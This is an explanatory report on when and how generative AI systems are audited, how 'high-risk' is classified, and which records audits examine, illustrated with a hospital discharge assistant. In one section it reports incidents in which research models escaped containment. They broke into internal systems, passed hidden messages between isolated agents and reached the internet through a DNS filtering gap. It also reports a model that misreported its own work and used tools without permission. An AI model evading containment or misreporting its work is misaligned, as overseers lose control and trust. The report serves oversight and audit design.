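# Audit stages in generative AI deployment and their link to risk assessment

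## What is an AI audit, and when is a generative AI system high-risk?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or code in response to a request. An AI audit checks evidence about such a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria in a structured way, and is done by someone independent of the people who built the system. The aim is assurance, which means justified confidence in a claim, based on checked evidence. Accountants have long audited company books on the same principle, but auditing algorithms is a newer practice. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) dates the field to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. An audit stage is a fixed point in a system's life when an audit takes place and can delay, restrict or stop the next step.

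Staff at a hypothetical hospital use an assistant, built on a vendor's language model, to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. The assistant drafts 10,000 summaries a month, and a clinician signs each one. One draft reads well and has the right diagnosis and drugs, but gives a dose of 50 milligrams where the patient's record has 5. The summary would score very well on the share of words that are correct, but the error could kill the patient, because the next doctor or pharmacist will act on the dose and may have no other record to check it against.

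Good prose makes this worse, because a clinician is less likely to suspect a wrong dose surrounded by 300 correct words than one in a garbled draft. Mökander and colleagues, drawing on a list of harms by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, warn that people may overestimate systems that seem human-like and then use them unsafely. The clinician's signature is a control, meaning a measure intended to reduce a risk, but it reduces this risk only if the clinician checks the dose against the record. So besides average quality, an auditor of the assistant has to assess how often drafts contain an error that could hurt someone, and what would catch it.

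### Audits and their neighbours

Writers on AI use the word "audit" in different senses. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper on how to report test results, applies it to formalised evaluations of a model or system by an organisation. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves it for technical checks and uses "assurance" for anything that also covers an organisation's processes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, stay closer to the accountant's sense: a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. This broader sense is more useful for decisions about deployment. A wrong dose can come from a weak model, a faulty link to the patient record, or a ward where nobody has time to read the output, and a test of the model alone would miss the last two.

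An audit produces findings, which are documented gaps between what the criteria require and what the auditor observed. Several other activities supply the audit's evidence or use its results.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves and produces a measurement, such as the share of test records from which the assistant copied every dose correctly. In *Audit Cards* (2025), the evaluation is the assessment run on the model during the audit. Red teaming is a kind of evaluation in which people or other models try to make the system fail. It produces examples of failures and the inputs that caused them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing it with broader testing because some problems surface only in sustained real-world use.

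Monitoring keeps a running record of the system's behaviour in operation and raises alerts when something changes. In certification, a certifying body issues a certificate stating that a product or organisation meets a named standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes this standard as covering policy, roles, supplier oversight, monitoring and internal audit. A certificate against it is therefore good evidence of how a company manages its AI work, but rather indirect evidence that a particular assistant gives correct doses.

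Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, and deciding whether they are acceptable, with reasons for the decision. Assessors distinguish inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, from residual risk, which is what remains given how well those controls work in practice. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) describes audit as the layer that takes in operational evidence to check claims about governance. For example, a risk assessment might rely on the claim that clinicians check every dose, and an auditor would look for evidence that they do.

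### Four distinctions

A compliance audit checks an AI system against a rule, while a risk audit looks for ways the system could cause harm, whether or not a rule covers them. Mökander and colleagues observe that policymakers tend to mandate audits against specific legal standards, while technology firms commission audits to find and reduce risks. A compliance audit is easier to repeat and enforce, but it can be no better than its criteria. Brundage and colleagues give the extreme example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system"; an auditor could confirm that and learn almost nothing. A risk audit avoids this problem but requires more judgement, so two competent auditors may well reach different findings.

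An audit before deployment can prevent harm, although the auditor has only tests and documents to rely on. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. After deployment, auditors can study how the system performs in real use, but by then its errors have already affected people. US courts were already using COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, warn that leaving external audits until after deployment can delay remedies while the harm spreads.

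A one-off audit assesses an AI system as it stood on particular dates. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and its users' habits change. In a continuous audit, the auditor keeps collecting evidence and reopens the conclusion when an assumption behind it fails. Unlike monitoring alone, this requires someone independent to compare the record with criteria and answer for the judgement. Periodic visits are still necessary. Automated checks can follow software settings from hour to hour, but an organisation's safety culture changes slowly, and an auditor has to talk to people to assess it.

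Finally, audits differ in who conducts them. An internal audit function sits inside the organisation and reports to the board, not to the teams it checks. A third-party audit is done by an outside organisation. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations run them so differently and rarely communicate the results. Third-party auditors may be free of conflicts of interest, but Brundage and colleagues point out that they often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

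Any combination of these choices is possible. For example, a hospital's internal auditors could run a one-off compliance audit before launch, and an outside firm could run a continuous risk audit afterwards.

### From choice of use to retirement

The life of a generative AI system starts before anyone has written any software, when an organisation decides what the system should do and for whom. The organisation or its supplier then selects a model and adapts it by writing standing instructions, connecting it to data such as patient records, and adding filters. Developers test the result, try it with a small group of users, and release it more widely. During operation, people monitor, correct and change the system, and they test it again after a large enough change. At retirement, the organisation switches the system off, keeps the records it may need later, and moves users to something else.

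The underlying model has its own life cycle. Its developer collects data, trains the model, adjusts its behaviour, tests it, releases it, and eventually replaces it, possibly while other companies' products still depend on it. Mökander and colleagues, who divide audits into governance, model and application audits, concede that the stages of development overlap in messy ways.

This chain usually involves three parties. The model provider trains the model, an application builder turns it into a product, and a deployer uses the product in its own work. EU law uses only two terms for them, provider and deployer. In the definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, a provider develops a system or model (or has one developed) and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The application builder is therefore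 also a provider, but of the system rather than the model. A hospital whose own IT department builds the assistant can be both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that a deployer who later changes a system's purpose, so that it becomes high-risk, can take on the provider's duties.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model that company builds on. Even a thorough audit of the model doesn't cover how the hospital has connected it to the drug records, so they want sector-specific checks alongside their own proposal.

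### Why generative systems are harder to audit

When a program calculates a dose from body weight by a fixed formula, a tester can work out the right dose for any weight and compare it with the program's. The assistant's discharge summaries have no single right answer, because two good doctors would write different ones, so the auditor has to define an error before counting any. Mökander and colleagues note that even "truthfulness" is hard to turn into a measure that works everywhere, and that the nearly limitless range of outputs makes it infeasible to protect against every risk in advance.

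The same paper notes that advanced models once tended to have one developer and one purpose, but now one company develops a model and many others adapt it for uses the developer may never have considered. If a model answers general medical questions well, an auditor still knows fairly little about how well it will copy a drug list from a messy record.

The system then changes as the vendor updates the model, the builder rewords an instruction, and staff begin to paste in notes from another department. Any of these changes can alter the drafts, even though the product keeps its name. Mökander and colleagues say it can be difficult even to know which version of an openly available model to audit, because people continually retrain these models and upload them again.

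Finally, no single organization has all the evidence. The vendor knows how it trained and tested the model, the builder has the instructions and filters, and the hospital has the patient records and the clinicians' corrections. An auditor may need evidence from all three to explain one wrong dose, but trade secrets and patient privacy make it hard to share. Some of the evidence may not exist. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the features of a system and its surrounding processes that make an audit possible, and they report that developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional. Missing records are arguably the hardest of these problems to solve, because testing cannot recover them, whereas an auditor can address open-ended outputs and frequent changes by testing more.

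### Three meanings of "high-risk"

Whether a system needs an audit often turns on whether it is "high-risk", and people use that term for three different things.

In one sense, "high-risk" is a legal category for AI systems. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. A system can be high-risk under product law if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, with a closed list of uses within them. One such use is sorting job applicants' CVs.

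For the listed uses, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, though a provider can claim an exemption if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. These draft guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

People may also use "high-risk" loosely for a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which is a separate category in the same Act. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and others build applications on it. Under *Article 51* of the *EU AI Act*, such a model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This label applies to the model, however it is used. For example, a CV sorter is a high-risk system whether it runs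 on a powerful model or a small one, while a recipe app is not high-risk even if it runs on the same powerful model.

In the remaining sense, "high-risk" is the label many organisations give to the top tier when they rank their own AI systems. They choose the criteria themselves, perhaps the worst plausible harm and the number of people exposed to it. The label has no force under the Act, but within the organisation it may well trigger an audit.

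The AI Act does not treat all generative AI as high-risk, but confusion between these meanings has led to a lasting belief that it does. Mökander and colleagues wrote that the Commission had classified generative AI as high-risk, so that providers would have to undergo conformity assessments, "audits by another name", though they noted in a footnote that the interpretation of the Act was uncertain. But the Commission's original proposal did not address general-purpose AI, as the Berkman Klein Center (2023) at Harvard explained, and legislators added rules for it after the release of ChatGPT. The error may come from an entry in an early parliamentary draft of the high-risk list. Negotiators had deleted that entry by April 2023, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) report. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing summarizes the final law as regulating systems by their risks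 and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

A conformity assessment is a process the manufacturer carries out to show that a product meets its requirements. The European Commission notes that for some simple products, no outside body takes part. In those cases, the assessment is not an audit in the sense used here.

Many systems built with generative AI are high-risk, because neither of the two routes exempts a system for being generative. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act* explainer states that generative AI, like ChatGPT, "will not be classified as high-risk", but this is true only of generative AI as a class. The Commission's draft would count high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be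 enough if the provider's marketing promotes them.

The hospital's assistant drafts discharge summaries, which is not a listed high-risk use under the Act, although sorting emergency patients by urgency is. The assistant could still be high-risk under product law. EU rules require an outside body to assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's analysis, so the assistant's status depends almost entirely on whether it is a medical device. It may well not be one if it only turns the existing record into a letter, but it probably is if it also offers clinical guidance for individual patients, such as a proposed dose. A patient who takes ten times the right dose is harmed just as much either way, which is reason enough for the hospital to put the assistant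 in its own top risk tier whatever its status under the Act.

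## Where in the lifecycle should an audit take place, and what can it stop?

Once the hospital has put its discharge assistant in the top risk tier, it has to decide when to audit the assistant. An audit before launch can prevent harm, and a later one can draw on evidence from real use, but some faults come from choices the vendor made while training the model, and the hospital can't correct those faults at any stage. One response is to audit several times, at different stages and in different organisations.

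### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues divide the work into three layers, which differ in what the auditors examine and how much they need to see.

| Layer | What auditors examine | Access they need | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The company that develops the model | Staff, premises and internal documents, sometimes training data | A full report for the directors, and reports for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
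| Model audit | The model, after initial training and before release | The model's parameters, training data and training objectives | A report on the model's properties and limitations |
| Application audit | A product built on the model, before and after launch | The interface that customers use, sometimes also the input data | Public results, and logs of the product's outputs and effects |

In a governance audit, the auditors check whether the company's management and quality controls could catch the risks of generative AI. They also document how the company built the model and who is responsible for what, so that someone can be held accountable for a later failure. Outsiders can see very little of this, so the auditors need broad access. IT auditors already get comparable access in other industries.

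Model auditors have to test a model before anyone knows all its uses. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing characteristics that relate to a specific risk, carry over predictably to applications, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance across many tasks, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and robustness, or how well the model performs on unusual input.

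An application audit has two parts. In the functionality audit, auditors check that the product's purpose is lawful and falls within the uses that the model's developer intended. In the impact audit, they study the product's effects on its users, other people and the environment, without considering its design. The ordinary customer interface often gives auditors enough access, but it would not for the hospital's assistant, because they can't tell whether a dose is wrong without seeing the patient's record.

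Auditors at each layer use what the others produce. Suppose a model audit shows that a model tends to misread tables of drugs. The auditor of the discharge assistant would then check whether the builder had allowed for this, for instance by passing drugs to the model one at a time. If dose errors still turn up in the assistant's logs, the vendor can use those logs to revise the model and its documentation. The next governance audit would check that the vendor has a process for receiving and acting on such feedback. This exchange can easily fail. For example, if the vendor never stated what the model was for, a functionality auditor has nothing to compare the hospital's use with.

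The three-layered approach is clearer about when audits should happen than about what they can stop. Mökander and colleagues treat how to ensure action after an audit as outside their scope. Governance auditors may recommend changes, but the provider decides whether to make them. The firmest rule is that unlawful or unethical applications should not reach the market, however well they perform. A provider could also stop a downstream product by refusing access to its model unless the product passes an application audit, but the provider would have to be willing to lose customers.

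Mökander and colleagues see no need to choose between auditing models and auditing applications, because auditors can work at several stages of the supply chain at once. A sceptic might say that only applications need auditing, since a model harms nobody until someone uses it. But some risks, such as those from the way a company gathers training data, are easier to manage upstream. A provider should also take precautions against the harms it can reasonably foresee in the stages it controls, even if others decide how to use the model.

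Researchers found that commercial facial analysis programs identified gender less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved the programs after the findings were published, which suggests that the main problem was poor risk management rather than the technology itself. An application auditor could have found the same gap in one product, but only the companies could fix it for all their customers.

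The objection is stronger for harms that depend on context. Mökander and colleagues accept that unjust discrimination is hard to assess in a model alone, because what counts as unjust varies between settings and jurisdictions. This is a good reason to audit applications as well, but it doesn't help a hospital that has inherited a fault from its vendor.

### Auditing during development

Mökander and colleagues think all three layers need outside auditors. In an earlier paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed putting auditors inside the company, where they could work alongside the developers. They borrowed from industries such as aerospace and medical devices. Their procedure has five steps, which they illustrate with invented examples, including a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

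The auditors begin with scoping, in which they establish what the product is for, which principles the company has committed to, and whom the product might harm. For the photo booth, they might ask whether it will work for everyone who uses it.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors work out who is building the product and who makes the decisions, and they interview those people. They also start listing the ways the product could fail and the effects of each failure, a technique engineers have long used.

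In the third step, auditors collect artefacts, meaning the documents that development should have produced, such as descriptions of the model and its data. They work from a checklist, so they can see which documents are missing.

The auditors start testing only after these steps. They run the system themselves, look for inputs that make it fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. For example, they could test the photo booth on people of different ages and skin colours.

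In the last step, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping step. They draw up a plan with the product team to reduce the risks and write a final report. The company can then launch the product, change it or abandon it.

The auditors write down the principles before they see any results, which makes it harder to relax the standards for a product that is nearly finished. But they still work for the company. Mökander and colleagues expect internal audits of generative AI to have limited effect, partly because managers can ignore recommendations that threaten the business. The effect of an early audit therefore depends largely on whether anyone has to act on its recommendations.

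### Five audit points for the hospital assistant

Suppose the hospital rules that its assistant cannot move to the next step while a serious audit finding is open, and that only the board can overrule this, in writing. The decision at each step is to go ahead, go ahead with conditions, or stop. The auditors report findings but do not make these decisions, because they would later have to audit their own choices.

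At the first audit point, approval of the use, there is no software to test. The auditors read the proposal to see what the assistant is for, what the worst plausible error would be, and how doctors write summaries today. The hospital's clinical safety committee then approves the use with conditions. The assistant may turn the existing record into a letter but may not propose a dose. The committee would have stopped a proposal to send summaries without a clinician's signature.

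When the hospital chooses a vendor's model, the auditors review each model's stated purpose, any independent checks of it, and the contract terms on updates. The medical director and the head of purchasing then decide together. They reject one vendor because its terms exclude clinical use, however good its drafts are. They approve another that permits clinical use and promises notice before it changes the model. Stopping costs least at this stage because the hospital has not signed anything.

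Before release, the auditors test the whole system on past patients' records and compare every dose in the drafts with the record. They also watch clinicians use the assistant in a small trial. Suppose they find that the assistant copies doses reliably from typed records but not from scanned letters, and that clinicians on night shifts tend to sign without opening the record. The medical director then decides on "go with conditions". The assistant runs only on wards with typed records, and the screen shows each dose next to its source. If a clinician in the trial had signed a tenfold overdose, the decision would have been "stop". If the assistant turns out to be a medical device, this audit could form part of the testing and certification that devices already undergo, as Mökander and colleagues suggest.

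A major change, such as the vendor replacing the model, undermines the evidence from the release audit, which concerned the old model. The auditors repeat the tests that the change could affect, and the medical director decides again. A stop at this point means staying on the old version. The hospital can only do that if its contract lets it keep the old version for a while. Otherwise the only way to stop the change is to switch the assistant off. (Which changes count as major is a question for monitoring after release.)

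An audit is still useful at retirement, because a patient may complain about a summary two years after the hospital has switched the assistant off, and someone will need the draft, the signed version and the logs. The auditors check that the hospital has kept these records, that the vendor no longer has access to patient data, and that clinicians have time to write summaries themselves. The head of records and the medical director then decide whether the shutdown has to wait. If the hospital is withdrawing the assistant because it is dangerous, the hospital should switch it off first and audit afterwards.

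### Why public release is too late

For the hospital, nothing much can go wrong before the trial, because nobody is using the assistant. An AI developer is in a different position. Its staff use new models before the public does, and they may give those models more access than any customer would. As Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out, requirements that apply only at public release do not address the risks of this earlier period. The company's safeguards may also be weaker then. In OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, the company notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.)

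Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate the risk. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the models wrote files to an internal service for storing software components, which let agents that should have been isolated leave each other messages. They reached the internet through the same service. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible.

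OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety, Heath reported in TIME (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold. The company also conceded that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

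The second incident came on 20 September. A research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a fresh run instead of resuming training of the model involved.

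An auditor who waited for public release would have examined neither model, because OpenAI never planned to release the first and abandoned the second. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applied its process for assessing severe risks to models deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases". OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development, but only for a model that had reached Critical, its highest capability threshold.

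OpenAI has since added earlier checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three stages: research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

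日本時事新聞 reports that once OpenAI's staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before staff use begins, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it would behave. Before public release, it runs further tests and reviews alerts from the period of staff use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

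These reviews come at the right points, but they are not audits in the sense used here, because the reviewers work for the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to the newspaper, outside testers come in only at the last step, after the company has been using the model internally. Bringing them in one step earlier would close most of the gap. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make this possible.

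A checkpoint could come even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

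Internal checks can stop a model. OpenAI has reported pausing one model's internal deployment after incidents. On 28 September 2026, it also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been aiming for an October launch. According to Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

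This is good evidence that a developer will give up a commercially valuable release because of its own tests. But it was not an audit, because OpenAI built the model, raised the concerns in internal testing, and decided that the results were not good enough. If it had decided they were good enough, outsiders would have had little way of knowing how close the decision was. An auditor could have checked whether the company set its standard before it saw the results, and whether it applied the same standard to earlier models.

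### Auditing what the developers understand

All the audits described so far examine systems, documents or organisations. Bodkin and colleagues propose examining whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI now writes at least three quarters of their new code. An engineer can approve code without understanding it, and a company where this is common may still have complete approval records.

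In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it without telling the team, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

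Auditors expect three levels of understanding from staff. Staff need a deep understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed. They need only be familiar with the key findings and the analysis of results. For the model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour, they need to know no more than the industry as a whole, whose knowledge is limited, so they can meet the standard even though nobody can fully explain a modern AI model. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

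The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team has to stop developing the contribution, and the company has to hold back every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. A team that doesn't attend the meeting within the time allowed faces the same restrictions until it does. An appeal does not lift the restrictions. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a failure, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

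Auditors could examine only a sample of contributions. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming failures are independent. With a quarter of contributions below standard, 17 audits would catch at least one with 99% probability. If only 5% were below standard, the same 17 audits would have about a 58% chance, and it would take 90 to reach 99%. Random auditing is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but rather poor at finding the one badly understood change that causes an accident. Auditors can improve the odds by picking contributions that look risky.

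Evidence on whether understanding is declining comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They compared the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand lines of code in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026. The rate fell to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew that much, the rate would have dropped to about 35%. The comment rates and the code growth cover somewhat different sets of changes, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that reviewers are spreading a similar amount of attention over much more code.

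The share of changes that received any review held up better, at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automated tools to submit very large numbers of changes. In the full sample, reviewers looked at fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024. The drop was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

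These figures are indirect evidence, because a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it, and public projects differ from the private work of the leading labs. The decline also affected changes with no detected AI use, either because AI was not the only cause or because the researchers missed some AI use. More direct evidence comes from randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading lab, so it is unknown how often teams would fail one.

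### Delay and formality

Companies complain that audit stages hold up releases and that they turn into paperwork. The first complaint is certainly true. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. Raji and colleagues accepted in 2020 that auditing is by nature slow and methodical and clashes with the usual pace of AI development, but they saw this as a reason to slow down where the stakes are high.

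A better reply is that late discoveries also cause delays. OpenAI had to abandon the model that escaped in September and restart its training. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, in research generally, fixing a flaw that has passed into a trained model means retraining it.

They also try to limit the time audits take by sampling. In their proposed pilot, two auditors would carry out 22 audits over three months, using about 1,000 hours of their own time and 150 hours of the lab's, not counting the time needed to set up access and introduce the auditors to the company. For a large developer, 150 hours is almost nothing. But the pilot's results would not be binding, so the estimate leaves out the work that would stop after a failed audit, which is probably the largest burden of a real audit stage.

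If the assistant does get accurate summaries to family doctors sooner, delaying its release harms patients as well as costing the hospital money. That is an argument for releasing it on a few wards, with conditions, while the auditors look into the remaining questions.

The second complaint is harder to answer. In the code-review figures, most changes still got a formal review but drew fewer comments, which is roughly the pattern to expect when a check is becoming a formality. Published criteria can make this worse. Mökander and colleagues warn that companies may learn to score well on a widely used metric without improving at what it was meant to measure.

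Comprehension audits have some protection against this. Teams get little notice, auditors choose some contributions at random, and the auditors are periodically replaced. A review board watches for signs that they are being too lenient, such as carrying out fewer audits than their budget allows. However, Bodkin and colleagues leave it to the company's engineering and research leaders, who also have release dates to meet, to enforce a stop. The auditors only monitor whether they do. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that competition could lead labs to weaken the audits, and they see outside mandates as the strongest remedy. They also concede that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit cannot detect when they don't.

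Auditors can fairly easily check whether a stop ordered at an audit stage works. 日本時事新聞 reports that since its automatic shutdown failed in September, OpenAI has built a central control system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researchers' own programs include a way to stop. An auditor can test such a system by giving the order and timing the result. The hospital's auditors could do the same by asking the medical director to have the assistant switched off on a Sunday night.

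## Which documents and records should an audit examine?

An audit should examine design records, test records, decision records and operating logs. An auditor can test an off switch by having someone use it, but most questions about an AI system concern past events, such as which model wrote a draft, who accepted a known risk, or whether anyone read the output before signing it. The auditor can answer those questions only from records that people and software made at the time.

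Design records describe what the builders set out to make. For the hospital's assistant, they would include its purpose, its data sources, the exact version of the model, the prompts (the builder's standing instructions to the model) and the retrieval sources (the parts of the patient record that the software looks up and passes to the model). The auditor mainly needs to know whether these records match the system in use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a cryptographic check that the model in production is the one that went through safety evaluation. It also suggests reviewing the change history for unauthorised or undocumented changes. Both checks should also cover the prompts.

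Test records should include the test cases, raw outputs and scores, since a summary can leave out awkward failures. Gomez and colleagues recommend checking that fixes address root causes rather than the specific prompts that exposed them. Suppose a tester found that the assistant turned "5.0 mg" of one drug into 50 mg. If the builder corrected the output for that drug alone, the assistant would pass a repeat of the test, but the fault would remain for every other drug.

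Decision records show who accepted which risk, on what evidence and why. They include board minutes, approvals with their conditions, and the organisation's statement of how much risk it will tolerate. An auditor can compare launches with the stated limits and look for any that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. Gomez and colleagues also suggest asking when the safety framework last halted or changed a decision. If it never has, either every proposal was safe or nobody applies the framework.

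Operating logs record each draft, the versions used to produce it, the clinician's edits, the signature and the times. Monitoring teams use these logs to spot problems as they arise, while auditors use them to check whether the organisation's claims about its controls are true.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Developers publish some design and test information in standard formats. A model card summarises a trained model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating such cards automatically. A datasheet, or data card, describes where a dataset came from, how people collected it and whom it represents. System cards extended the practice to the risks of deployment, as *Knowledge Cards* (2026) recounts.

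Model cards often lack the information an auditor most needs. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Only about 60% named unsuitable uses, and about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's workings. A larger analysis cited in *MetaGAI*, however, found that evaluation sections were often missing or incomplete too. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten cards and three earlier surveys of cards with 26 ethics guidelines, and concluded that developers concentrate on capability and reliability and neglect fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

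A datasheet describes a particular dataset, usually one used for training or testing. It doesn't cover the patient's own record, which the model receives only at the time of use and which may well be the source of a wrong dose.

System cards should close these gaps, but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most published ones focus on the model and omit the parts of the system around it, such as access controls, isolation, rate limits, and logging and retention. Only a few include a running history of failures in use and their fixes.

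Official guidance has the same bias towards models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) originally considered covering whole systems in its documentation standard, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed narrowing the scope to datasets and models. The resulting draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026, and NIST hopes it will become a voluntary standard (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from the way components interact (CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*). The hospital's assistant illustrates this risk, since its parts could each pass inspection separately and still produce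 a wrong dose together.

Even a complete card is the developer's own account. It gives an auditor a list of claims to check and sometimes shows where the evidence should be.

### Technical documentation under Annex IV

The EU AI Act requires a much fuller file for high-risk systems. The amended Article 11, as given on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system reaches the market and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Annex IV lists nine items that the documentation must include at a minimum. The table below follows the wording on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page and adds a question that an auditor might ask about each item in the last column.

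| Item | What the provider must document | A question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, provider and version, and how it relates to earlier versions; the other hardware, software and AI systems it interacts with; software versions and update requirements; the forms in which the provider supplies it; the hardware it runs on; pictures, if it is part of a physical product; the user interface; instructions for use | Is this the version now in use? |
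| 2(a)–(d). Design and data | Development steps, including any pre-trained systems or outside tools; design choices, with their reasons, assumptions and trade-offs; what the system optimises for and the output it should produce; architecture and computing resources; datasheets on the training data, covering origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Which parts came from another company, and what did the provider change? |
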